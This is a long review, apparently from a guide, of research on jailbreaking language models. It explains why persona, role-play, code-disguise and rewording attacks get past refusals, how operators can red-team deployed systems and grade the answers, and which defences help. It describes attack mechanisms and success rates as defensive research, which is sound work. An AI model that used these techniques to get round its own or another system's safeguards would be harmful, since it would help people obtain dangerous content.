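Competing objectives would predict the DAN result, in which the model registers the harm but does not move towards refusing. CodeAttack looks like mismatched generalisation, since the model hardly registers the harm and represents the prompt much as it does harmless ones. The contrast does not depend on the choice of layer, as DAN prompts raised the harmfulness signal from layer 12 to layer 28, while the signal for CodeAttack stayed near zero throughout the network.

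PAIR fits neither account well. Its prompts activated the refusal direction, but the model complied anyway. Chua and colleagues suggest that the rewording resembles educational or safety-minded text, which would explain the low harmfulness score. But if a model can comply while its refusal direction is strongly active, other factors must also affect whether it refuses.

As the model answered, the signals for DAN and PAIR rose to the level of an ordinary harmful answer. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model often detects harmful content while producing it, but too late to change its answer. The signals recovered only partly for CodeAttack, and the training method the researchers built on these signals also helps least against that attack.

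On a second model, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, CodeAttack again overlapped with harmless prompts. But DAN scored moderate to high on both directions, so the suppressed refusal signal was less clear than on Llama. The researchers checked the geometry of the directions in three more model families but report attack measurements only for Llama and Qwen.

The main weakness is that a single attack represents each class. Results for CodeAttack are weak evidence about structural attacks that don't use code, such as fragments, indirect references, overload or a custody chart. DAN is likewise only one style of persona. The measurements also cover only successful prompts, and without failed ones for comparison, they cannot show that the lowered signals caused the success. Nobody has made the same measurements on closed commercial models, because outsiders cannot read their activations.

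### Harm that registers but does not lead to refusal

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, fill part of this gap for role-play. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, which removes much of the difference in style that affects the AdvBench and UltraChat comparison. They put both into four role-play settings, such as a military intelligence task or a historical case analysis. Across four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, average refusal rates ranged from 41% to 99% for the plain requests and from 0% to 10% inside the role-play.

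To see what changed, they compared the harmful-minus-harmless difference with role-play, δ, to the same difference without it, r. Their score is (δ · r) ÷ (r · r). If r is (3, 4), as in the toy example, and role-play shrinks the difference to (2.4, 3.2), the score is 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8. A score of 1 means the difference kept its full strength along the original direction, and 0 means it has no strength left in that direction.

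When role-play turned a refusal into an answer, the score in the late layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens where the answer begins. When the model still refused, the score at those tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. Chowdhury and colleagues call this weakening "safety-relay attenuation". The model still distinguishes the harmful request from its harmless twin, but much less of that distinction reaches the start of its answer.

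They also added the missing difference back at the start of the answer, which restored refusal in every case at the best settings. This test was exploratory, because they built and tested the correction on the same requests. A stricter test on Llama-3.1-8B used held-out requests. Replacing the output of three attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) with the output recorded without the fictional scenario cut harmful compliance by 56 percentage points. Activity at the start of the answer therefore influences refusal. But a similar edit, which shifted that activity towards its average without the scenario, raised refusals of harmless requests by 34 points on Llama and 87 on Gemma, so it did not simply restore the models' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

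Their results make it harder to separate role-play from structure. They divided each role-play prompt into a persona, a scenario, and a closing segment with the task, rules and output instructions. Adding the closing segment to the scenario raised harmful compliance by 54 points on average, and adding the scenario to the closing segment raised it by 38. Adding the persona to both raised it by only 12 more.

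The persona had less room to raise compliance, which was already above 50% before it was added. Even so, the larger effects came from the scenario and the instructions about what to produce, and such instructions also account for much of the effect of a structural attack. Some of what researchers measure as role-play may be a change of task inside a story, as with the inspector's notebook.

The study covers English requests and four role-plays written by the researchers. In the comparison of refusal rates and signals, three of the four models also lost their usual system message when the role-play was added, which could explain part of the change. Gemma had no system message in either condition but showed the same pattern, with scores of about 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the answer.

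### Why some attacks work on several models

If an attack exploits something that many models have in common, it should work on many of them. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tests this with 33 attacks on 20 open-weight models. An attack was more likely to transfer from one model to another if it was strong on the first and the two models represented harmless prompts in similar ways. The researchers then made pairs of models more alike by training one on the other's answers to harmless requests. Attacks transferred more often afterward, which suggests that similar representations help cause transfer.

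Persona attacks transferred far more often than ciphers. The researchers argue that this is because personas use ordinary language, which models represent in similar ways, while ciphers exploit quirks of individual models. Differences in ability may also contribute. A cipher cannot transfer to a model that can't read it, as GPT-3.5 Turbo's failure with Base64 shows, but that barrier disappears once the model learns to read the cipher.

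Some attacks don't transfer even between similar models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes attacks that manipulate a language model's internal representations directly instead of its input text. These attacks succeeded on the model they were built for and failed on others. Ordinary users of a commercial assistant can only send it input, so this finding matters less to an operator than the difference between personas and ciphers. A persona that works on a public model is worth testing on a related one, but a cipher's failure on one model is poor evidence that another will resist it.

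### Does a harmfulness probe catch role-play more easily?

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input instead of its text. If role-play leaves the harmfulness signal intact and structural attacks remove it, a probe for harmfulness should catch role-play more readily than structural attacks. The DAN and CodeAttack results on two models support this prediction, and Chowdhury and colleagues' scores at the request support the part about role-play.

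The closest thing to a direct test is *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained probes to separate plain harmful prompts from harmless ones and then applied them to seven attacks on five older models. On Llama-2-7B, the probes were about 99% accurate on plain prompts from roughly the tenth layer onwards. But at every layer they missed CodeChameleon, a code-based attack, and DeepInception, which places the request in a fictional scenario. This complicates the simple version of the inference, under which the probes should have caught DeepInception.

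The probes built by He and colleagues may have been measuring something closer to refusal than to harmfulness. The readings came from the last token of the prompt, and when the researchers translated the probes' directions into words, two of the three types gave words such as "Sure" on the safe side and "cannot" on the harmful side. This would also explain why the probes classified PAIR as harmful in the final layers, while Chua and colleagues found its harmfulness signal low and its refusal signal high. If so, DeepInception may resemble DAN, in that the model registers harm at the request but shows little sign of refusal afterwards. This is a guess, because nobody has measured the two signals separately for DeepInception on that model. A probe described as a harmfulness detector can miss role-play if it reads the wrong position.

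A strong average signal is also not enough to make a useful detector. Chowdhury and colleagues' scores compare groups of matched requests inside the same role-play, but a deployed probe has to apply a fixed threshold to one prompt at a time. If a military scenario raises the scores of harmless and harmful requests alike, the probe can wrongly flag harmless requests for war fiction even if the difference between the two groups remains. The scores also depend on knowing which tokens make up the request. A reconstruction attack scatters the request, so there may be no single place to measure it.

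On this evidence, an operator of a small open model can reasonably expect a harmfulness probe run on the request to work better against a DAN-style persona than against a request disguised as code. It does not support expecting the same difference between role-play and structural attacks in general. PAIR is a further problem because it mainly changes the wording, yet it still scored below harmless prompts. Running the probe on the answer as well should help, since even CodeAttack then scored differently from harmless requests, though by a smaller margin than the other attacks.

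A proper test would use several attacks from each family and compare the share a probe catches from each family at the same false positive rate. The harmless traffic would have to include fiction, code and charts, or the probe could do well by flagging unusual forms. None of these studies reports that comparison, so an operator who wants to rely on a probe has to run the test on their own model.

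## How to test a system against restructured requests

An operator testing a deployed model needs forbidden requests, ways to restructure them, and a reliable method for judging whether an answer gives real help. The most detailed public example is the evaluation that Timm and colleagues ran for FAR.AI in July 2026. They combined 67 known techniques into 1,500 attacks and tried them on the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok.

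### Requests that stay harmful in any wording

A good test request stays forbidden however someone phrases it. Suppose the bookshop tests its assistant with "Tell me about the inspector so that I can ruin the book for my sister". A restructured version may lose the part about the sister, leaving a request that the assistant is allowed to answer, and the tester would then wrongly record a leak. "Who is the murderer?" avoids this problem, because any version that keeps its meaning is still a request for the ending.

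Timm and colleagues used 360 requests, spread evenly over five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half form a set called DeepHarm, which contains requests for specific technical information with no stated purpose. A language model drafted these, and two outside specialists rated each one on whether it made scientific sense, whether it could do harm beyond ordinary legitimate uses, and whether someone could make it sound innocent without changing its content. The requests in the other half, called Propensity, openly state a harmful aim, and specialists did not review them.

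The specialists agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where many procedures also have industrial or educational uses. As a check, the researchers asked the four models whether each request was harmful, and 1,439 of the 1,440 ratings were "harmful". But the researchers counted a blocked or refused reply as a "harmful" rating, so the check is weak for a model behind a strict filter.

### Refusal without an attack

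The tester should also send every request in plain form. Timm and colleagues sent each plain request ten times and counted it as answered if any of the ten replies gave real help. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. Almost all the help that Grok and Gemini later gave under attack was therefore due to the attacks.

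The researchers also recorded how often each company's interface blocked a plain request before the model generated anything. Claude Fable 5's interface blocked every plain request, so the baseline doesn't measure how well the model itself would have refused. Gemini's interface blocked nearly all the biology requests and almost none of the others. Grok's blocked more than 80% of the biology requests, 39% of the chemistry ones and few of the rest. An operator who logs interface blocks and model refusals separately can see which subjects are protected by both and which by only one.

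### Single techniques, combinations and unseen families

Testing one technique at a time shows which change of form gets through, but each family of techniques needs several attacks because a single attack can change the result for the whole family. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 attacks on 11 models. On the commercial models, attacks that re-encode or disguise the prompt seemed to have an advantage of 2.3 percentage points over other kinds, but leaving out one code-based attack turned this into a disadvantage of 1.7 points. An attack's settings also affect its success rate. One attack used a second language model to write its prompts, and its success rate against the open model Qwen3-8B ranged from 27% to 61% depending on which model wrote them.

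A test should also combine techniques, since techniques that fail separately may succeed together. Timm and colleagues built 1,500 attacks, each around one of their 23 core strategies. For 1,000 of them, they drew the other components at random. For the other 500, one experienced red-teamer chose components that tend to work in practice. The random attacks can be used to estimate how common working combinations are, and comparing them with the expert's attacks shows how much a skilled person can improve on chance.

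A tester should also withhold some entire families of restructured requests, not just individual prompts, from whoever builds the defence. If the bookshop trains its filter on some custody charts and tests it on others, the result will overstate how well the filter works, because it was trained on prompts of the same kind. The bookshop could instead train the filter on charts and ciphers and test it on indirect references and scattered fragments.

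According to the security vendor F5, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for 18 days in June 2026 after a US government order. The order followed research at Amazon on a technique that got the model to write exploit code. The model returned on 1 July with a retrained classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. That is a good result against a known technique, but it does not show how well the classifier would block an unfamiliar one.

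FAR.AI's test has the same limitation. Timm and colleagues adapted published techniques instead of copying them, because companies tend to patch prompts that circulate widely. But most of the underlying ideas were public, and the companies may have trained their defences on them. The evaluation therefore measures resistance to known kinds of attack in new combinations.

### Screening 1,500 attacks

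Running every attack on every request and all four models would have taken 2.16 million prompts. The researchers used a three-stage funnel instead, and decided separately for each model and domain whether an attack went on to the next stage:

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| First screen | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| Second screen | 24 new ones | 12 (50%) |
| Full test | 72 | 54 (75%) |

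An attack counted as universal if it passed the full test in at least one domain. Each domain has 36 requests from each set, so an attack could not pass by succeeding only on DeepHarm or only on Propensity.

The first screen takes only 240,000 prompts and loses few good attacks. An attack with a true success rate of 75% has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least four times in eight, compared with about a one in 200 chance for an attack with a true rate of 10%.

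An attack that succeeds on exactly 54 of 72 requests meets the 75% bar, but its success rate has a 95% interval of about 64% to 84%, so some attacks just above the bar are probably no better than some just below it. The bar also misses partial failures. An attack that got real help with half of the chemistry requests would not count as universal, but it would still worry an operator.

### Results and what zero successes allow

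| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | 95% interval | Universal, of 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 5.0% to 8.0% | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1.1% to 2.8% | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0% to 0.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0% to 0.4% | 0 |

The red-teamer's choices raised the share of universal attacks from 6.3% to 77% on Grok and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini. The red-teamer mostly exploited the same weaknesses more effectively, since random and expert attacks did best in the same domains. An operator without an expert can therefore use random search to find the weak areas, but will badly underestimate how weak they are.

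The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals, which remain usable when the count is very small or zero. For a share *p* observed in *n* trials, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

When no attack succeeds, the rule of three gives a simpler upper limit. If a share *p* of all possible attacks worked, the chance of finding no successful attack in *n* random tries would be (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. With 1,000 tries, the limit is about 0.3%. This limit is slightly lower than the Wilson limit because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.

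A system that passed all 1,000 random tests could still be vulnerable to around 300,000 attacks of the kind the researchers were looking for, which is 0.3% of the more than 100 million valid combinations. This figure is rough because the researchers spread their sample evenly over the core strategies instead of over all combinations. The rule doesn't apply to the 500 expert attacks, because one person chose them rather than sampling at random.

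### What the costs mean

The researchers also estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Their simpler measure divides their spending on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks the search found, which gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The other measure estimates the cost to an attacker who needs only one working jailbreak. This attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests, tests the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that works. The calculation discounts near-duplicates because variations on one idea are not separate chances to succeed. In biology, no attack was universal on either model. In the other domains, the estimated cost is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. Without the initial screening on 8 requests, a cyber jailbreak for Gemini would cost about $6,200 instead of $581.

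The two measures rank the models in the same order but can give different weakest domains for the same model. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts Grok's cyber domain at $24, the cheapest of all. In the single-attacker model, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where any attack worked on Grok. The announcement also claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain. The technical report contradicts this, because $58 is the average cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and no attack was universal in biology on Grok 4.5.

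Where Timm and colleagues found no working attacks, they report a cost of more than $14,200. They get this figure from the rule of three, assuming that about three of the attacks in the pool would have worked. It is best read as an average, because a lucky attacker would pay less. If 0.3% of candidates worked, about one attacker in ten would find a working attack within the first 35 candidates. The figure is the same for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the biology domain of the two weaker models, so it can't be used to rank them. All these costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

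### Grading the substance of answers

A tester has to judge the whole answer, because a model may apologise and then give the information, or promise to help and then write something useless. Timm and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini grade every answer in three ways. One grader scored how far the answer complied, and another how relevant it was to the original request. A third checked it against a rubric, a list of the harmful details that a real answer would contain. For the bookshop, the rubric might list the murderer's name, the motive and the arrest. An answer counted as a success only if it scored at least 0.75 on compliance and relevance and contained at least half of the listed details.

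The researchers then compared the graders with human labels on 600 answers:

| Human verdict | Graders counted a success | Graders counted a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real help (246) | 188 | 58 |
| No real help (354) | 8 | 346 |

The graders agreed with people on 89% of the answers, but their mistakes were lopsided. They missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failures, so they tend to make a system look safer than it is. A tester who knows both error rates can correct for them:

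true rate = (measured rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false-flag rate)

A measured success rate of 50% would then mean a true rate of (0.50 − 0.023) ÷ (1 − 0.236 − 0.023), or about 64%.

This correction is accurate only if the error rates carry over. The researchers chose the 400 answers from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro so that the graders had counted about half of them as successes. The correction is therefore most believable for an attack with a measured rate near 50%, and could be far off for one near 5% or 95%. All 246 real successes came from those two models and none from the other 200 answers, which were from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so nobody knows how often the graders would miss a success on a Claude or GPT model.

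The human labels have weaknesses too. The labellers were red-teamers, not chemists or biologists, and they judged whether an answer was specific enough to check, not whether it was correct. Reviewers later rechecked the 84 answers where the graders and the labellers disagreed, without seeing either verdict. They changed 18 of the human labels, which lowered the miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. But they did not recheck the answers where the two had agreed, so the review could only improve the graders' measured accuracy.

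Grader error might help explain why no attack was universal in biology on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The graders missed 20 of 60 real successes in biology. If they missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that always worked would score about 67% on average and usually fall short of the 75% bar. But ten expert attacks cleared that bar in biology on the older Grok 4.3, so the graders do not miss that many successes for every attack. The heavy blocking of biology requests also suggests a real defence. Grok 4.5 probably did improve in biology, but a tester should read some of the answers the graders rejected before relying on a count of zero universal attacks.

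### What the grader sees

Restructured requests also complicate grading, because the grader needs a description of what the attacker wanted. Hong and colleagues graded the same saved answers twice with HarmBench, a standard grader that receives a description of the forbidden behaviour along with the answer. When they used the disguised prompt as the description, HarmBench marked 83% to 94% of the answers as harmful, depending on which model had written the attack prompts. When they used the original plain request, it marked 3% to 18% as harmful.

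The custody chart shows how both figures can be wrong. A grader given only the request for a chart may count any completed chart as a success, even one that puts the wrong character in custody. If the grader is given only "Who is the murderer?", it may not recognize a grid of marks as an answer. It is better to give the grader the plain request, an explanation of how to read the answer, and the correct ending to compare it with.

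The choice of grader can change whether a defence appears to help or hurt. Hong and colleagues tested a defence that adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt. With the defence, the attack success rate rose by 3.2 points according to their main grader, which is given only the answer. It showed no clear change according to HarmBench, and fell by 2.0 points according to a simple check for refusal phrases. The phrase check is the least trustworthy of the three because it can count a harmful answer as safe if it begins with a warning. Anyone comparing two defences should use the same grader and inputs for both, and publish those settings with the results.

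### When the disguise spoils the answer

A low attack success rate can also mean that the model failed to understand the disguise, as happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Base64. Hong and colleagues found this pattern in five small open models. Ministral-8B, for example, gave harmful answers to 55% of plain requests but only 25% on average under attack. Across the five models, attacks turned a harmful answer into a harmless one in 20.3% of cases, compared with 4.2% for six commercial models. The attacks produced new harmful answers at almost the same rate in both groups, about 21% and 20%. The small models gave fewer harmful answers under attack than to plain requests because they often could not read code-style prompts, reversed text or pictures made of typed characters, not because they were safer.

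Even when the model understands the request, decoding it or disguising the answer can introduce mistakes. Researchers call this loss of quality the "jailbreak tax", after a 2025 paper by Nikolić and colleagues. Timm and colleagues did not measure it, since they did not check whether answers were accurate. They cite 2026 work by Zhu and colleagues in which the loss disappears as models become more capable, and conclude that nobody should rely on this loss for safety.

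An operator can use harmless content to measure how much a disguise reduces the model's accuracy. The bookshop could ask for a chart of which characters are in London in each chapter and compare its accuracy with that of answers to plain questions about the same facts. For a general-purpose model, a tester can put difficult exam questions with known answers into each disguised form and see how far the score falls. If the score barely falls, the model remains nearly as accurate when an attacker uses the disguise. A large drop makes the attack less dangerous for now, but the tester should repeat the measurement whenever the operator changes the model.

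### Harmless requests in the same forms

The London chart can also serve as a harmless counterpart to the custody chart. Every restructured request in the test needs a harmless counterpart with the same structure, because otherwise a filter that blocks all charts will look effective.

Hong and colleagues show how misleading attack results can be without this check. They tested a simple filter that replaced any answer that looked like a refusal or contained a banned phrase. On the commercial models, it cut the attack success rate from 26.5% to 2.7%, the best result of any defence they tried on those models. But it also cut accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions by 61 percentage points, from a baseline of 89%.

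The choice of harmless tasks also matters, because a defence can harm performance on some tasks and not others. A defence that makes random changes to the prompt left the multiple-choice scores of the small open models almost unchanged, but lowered their scores on two tests of following detailed instructions by 13 and 14 points. An operator whose customers ask for tables, code and translations should test the defence on those tasks.

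Existing test sets cover only part of this. XSTest has 450 prompts, pairing harmless requests that sound dangerous with unsafe lookalikes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page lists the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models well. It also tests alarming wording rather than unusual form. *FORTRESS* (2025) comes closer, with 500 adversarial prompts by expert red-teamers, each paired with a harmless counterpart. Each adversarial prompt has its own rubric of four to seven questions, so a grader does not have to apply one general standard to very different answers.

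The rule of three applies to harmless requests too. If a filter flags none of 300 harmless charts, its false positive rate on charts could still be as high as 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless charts with no false flags.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

*Toward a safer future* (2026), by the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a public index on 1 December 2026 that combines results on refusals and harmless requests into a single score. The index uses the company's versions of four public evaluations, FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench, along with its own AA-Safety-Adversarial, which tests whether refusals hold under common attack techniques. It covers harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right answer is more often a matter of judgement.

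The score is a weighted mean of two rates, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on refusals. A single score hides differences that matter to an operator. If refusals counted double, a model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 80, and so would a model that refused 75% and answered 90%. The bookshop might reasonably prefer the second model, and a laboratory supplier might prefer the first, so a buyer should look at both rates.

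Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their makers' own services, with whatever filters those include, and runs open-weight models locally without a safety classifier. The local setup is realistic, because someone who downloads a model can leave the filter out. But a company that puts its own filter around an open-weight model needs to test the combination, because the index measures only the model.

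### Attacks that adapt

The biggest gap in FAR.AI's evaluation is that all 1,500 attacks were fixed in advance. Some included a follow-up message, but its text didn't depend on the model's answer. Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise an attack based on the target's behaviour, because these are too expensive to run on hundreds of requests. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the strongest defences, where fixed attacks stop making progress.

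Hong and colleagues found that 16 attacks on GPT-5.2 had an average success rate of 4.7%, but one that searches for better prompts as it goes reached 41.8%. An operator who looked only at the average would have missed the model's main weakness, so a test report should always include the worst result. Skilled people also adapt their attacks. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute reports that the institute's testers broke every system they tried. This took them from about ten minutes for some harmful content to several hours for biological misuse, which suggests that even defences that eventually fail can delay attackers.

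An operator with a limited budget can run the fixed attacks first, because they are cheap and easy to repeat after every change to the system. Once the system passes them, the operator can start paying skilled testers for a fixed number of hours and record how long each successful attack takes.

### Later models

FAR.AI's results apply only to the versions it tested. FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic had retrained the classifier, so the result of zero does not apply to the version released in June. Newer versions are not always safer. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, compared with ten for Grok 4.3, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5.

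Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by an AI security company, has results for models released since then. It reports the chance that a single attempt at a jailbreak gets help with a chemical or biological weapon, and keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. These are its figures from November 2026:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
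| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are not comparable with FAR.AI's counts, because a single success on one request is much easier to get than an attack that works on three quarters of a domain. GPT-6.2 Sol is therefore not necessarily weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol. Fifty independent attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra in chemistry would still have about a 51% chance of at least one success.

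Gray Swan also runs public competitions, in which people can adapt to what the model does. In the competition held from 16 to 27 November, the success rate per attempt across 24 models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The gap between the best and worst defended models was still wide four months after FAR.AI's test.

The gap between particular companies may have narrowed. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* give Grok 4.7 a score of 93.3 for resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injections, slightly above Claude Fable 5.1's 92.3. SpaceXAI may have strengthened its safeguards since July, but F5 uses different attacks from FAR.AI and combines jailbreaks and prompt injections in one score. Running FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on the newer models would be a better test.

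## How to make the model judge the underlying request

When a test finds a form that gets through, the developer can train the model on that form or try to make its refusals depend on what the user wants. The second approach is more ambitious because it should also work on forms that nobody has tried yet.

### Training on restructured examples

Ordinary refusal training pairs plain harmful requests with refusals. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way on 5,000 harmful and 30,000 harmless requests. The model complied with 3.5% of plain harmful requests, but with 50% of harmful requests rewritten in the past tense and 45.5% of those placed inside popular role-play prompts. Adding more data of the same kind did not fix the problem, since the model had complied with fewer of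 the role-play requests (31.5%) when trained on a smaller set.

Plain refusal training can make a structural attack more effective. When Chua and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of PAIR, the rewording attack, fell from 47% to under 5%, but CodeAttack's rose from 35% to 45.5%. A developer who tested only reworded requests would have thought the training had worked.

Wang and colleagues blame shortcuts, since a model can learn to say "I'm sorry" from superficial features of plain requests without using what it knows about harm. When they judged their model on the best of 64 sampled answers, the role-play figure fell from 45.5% to 5%, which suggests the model had the knowledge to refuse. However, a model would pass this test even if it refused only once in 64 tries.

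The obvious fix is to train on disguised requests too. In consistency training, the developer pairs each disguised request with its plain version and trains the model to treat them alike. The bookshop would pair the custody chart with "Who is the murderer?" Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, compare two ways of doing this. The older way collects refusals of the plain requests once and trains the model to repeat them. In the new way, the model answers the disguised request afresh at each step, and a frozen copy that sees only the plain request scores every token:

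δ = log(probability from the model, given the disguised request) − log(probability from the frozen copy, given the plain request)

Suppose the model gives the first mark in the custody grid a probability of 0.5, while the frozen copy, which has just read a question about the murderer, gives it 0.001. Then δ is log(500), or about 6.2, and training lowers it. The method works only if the frozen copy already refuses the plain request.

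With just 100 pairs, both methods cut the success rate of unseen PAIR prompts from between 32% and 38% to 4% or less on three small models. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacking model against each defended one. It broke 12% and 4% of the test cases on two Qwen models trained the older way, and 0% and 1% on those trained the new way. (The paper's abstract gives a worse average for the older method than its detailed results do.)

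This is good evidence that the training carries over to new subjects and some new wordings. It is much weaker evidence about new forms, because the training and test prompts both came from PAIR.

There is also evidence that training on disguised examples may be unnecessary. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads. Trained only on plain harmful requests, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% when the training also included handwritten jailbreaks and machine-optimised strings. Both versions wrongly refused about 10% of harmless requests in a test of over-refusal. A particular attack could still succeed often despite the high average rejection rate. In Chua and colleagues' experiment, CodeAttack succeeded almost half the time against the Llama model with plain refusal training, although the average attack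 success rate was only 15.7%.

### Stating the intent before answering

A developer can also train the model to write down what the user wants before it answers. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, call their version Intent-FT. For the training data, they had a second model, DeepSeek-V3, state the intent behind each of 100 disguised harmful requests and then write a safe reply. They also gave DeepSeek-V3 the plain version of each request, so it did not have to infer the intent from the disguised one. They added 500 harmless requests, each with a stated intent and a normal answer. In use, the system adds a marker after the user's text to prompt the model to state the intent first.

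For the bookshop, one example might contain the custody chart, the statement "The user wants to know who is arrested at the end", and a refusal. Another might contain the chart of who is in London, a statement that the user wants to follow the characters' movements, and the finished chart. The statements don't label requests as harmful or harmless, because Yeo and colleagues worried that a wrong label would make the model refuse a harmless request.

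These are the attack success rates before and after the training:

| Attack | What it changes | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | Adds nested fiction | 49% → 0% | 63% → 6% | 86% → 0% |
| PAIR | Rewords the request, often with a scenario | 88% → 19% | 99% → 22% | 98% → 40% |
| Adaptive attack | Adds a template and an optimised string | 90% → 7% | 99% → 49% | 63% → 0% |
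| Dictated opening | Fixes how the answer begins | 41% → 3% | 56% → 3% | Not tested |

Extra refusal training on plain requests left PAIR's success rate at 96% or higher on all three models, so Intent-FT clearly helped beyond what refusal training could do. But the evidence is mostly about fiction and rewording. The dictated opening is the only clearly structural attack in the table, and the marker may explain much of the improvement there, since it makes the model start with an intent whatever opening the attacker wanted. Yeo and colleagues left out cipher attacks because these succeeded less than half the time on undefended models, so it remains unknown whether the trained model could state the intent of an encoded request.

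The rates also count an attack as successful only if a grading model scored the answer 10 out of 10 for harmfulness. On Qwen, the adaptive attack's average score after training was still 7.5. The answers counted as failures must therefore have averaged about 5, which is still quite harmful.

Stating the intent helps only if the model acts on it. Yeo and colleagues gave the original models PAIR prompts that had previously worked, along with statements of intent written by the trained models. GPT-4.1 mini then refused nearly all of the prompts, but Qwen improved much less.

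### Recovering the request at run time

An operator who cannot retrain the model can put similar steps around it. SAID, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SAID*, designed for models available only through an ordinary text interface, has three stages. If a reader asks the bookshop for the custody chart, they work like this:

1. SAID asks the assistant to summarise the user's goal in one sentence without answering, and to ignore stories, formatting and indirect phrasing. A good summary would be "The user wants to know which characters are in custody at the end." If the input is longer than 500 tokens, SAID splits it and summarises each part.
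2. SAID puts a short fixed phrase before each summary and sends the result to the assistant as a probe. Chen and colleagues choose the phrase for each model by testing 50 candidates, and "Can I" did well on one of them. The question is now plain enough for the assistant to recognise a spoiler and decline.
3. SAID searches the replies for expressions such as "I cannot". If it finds one in any reply, it declines the original request. Otherwise it sends that request to the assistant unchanged.

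This defence depends on the summary capturing the underlying request. If the assistant writes "The user wants a chart about the characters", the probe has nothing to refuse, and the original request goes through. Splitting the input could also fail against a reconstruction attack, because pieces of the forbidden question may land in different parts, so that no summary contains the whole question. *DoubtProbe* (2026) objects more generally that such defences rely on the same interpretation that the attack is designed to manipulate.

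Chen and colleagues graded answers for harm from 1 (safe) to 5, so their results are not attack success rates. They also had a model grade answers to 800 ordinary requests for quality, again out of 5. Each cell shows the score without and with SAID:

| Model | Harm, DeepInception | Harm, altered chat format | Harm, average of six attacks | Quality on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.68 → 1.00 | 3.70 → 1.00 | 4.34 → 1.05 | 3.84 → 3.76 |
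| Llama-2-7B | 1.20 → 1.00 | 2.20 → 1.00 | 1.55 → 1.03 | 4.06 → 4.00 |
| Guanaco-13B | 4.54 → 1.94 | 3.84 → 1.08 | 4.16 → 1.27 | 3.66 → 3.39 |
| Vicuna-13B | 3.14 → 1.00 | 2.58 → 1.00 | 3.05 → 1.03 | 4.01 → 3.97 |

The results are strong against nested fiction and the one structural attack, which tampers with the format that separates the operator's text from the user's. The other four attacks were optimised strings and reworded prompts. None of the six used ciphers, code or scattered fragments, and nobody attacked SAID with knowledge of how it works. All four models date from 2023. A newer model should write better summaries, but it can also follow more elaborate disguises.

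SAID raised the average time per generated token by 4% to 34%. The user's wait may grow by more than that, because a short request with three goals needs five calls to the model: one to summarise, three to probe and one to answer.

Refusing after any failed probe also increases false alarms. If each harmless goal had a 2% chance of triggering a refusal, a request with five independent harmless goals would have a nearly 10% chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of being wrongly refused. SAID is therefore likely to refuse long, complicated requests most often, even when they are harmless.

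### Coupling harmfulness to refusal

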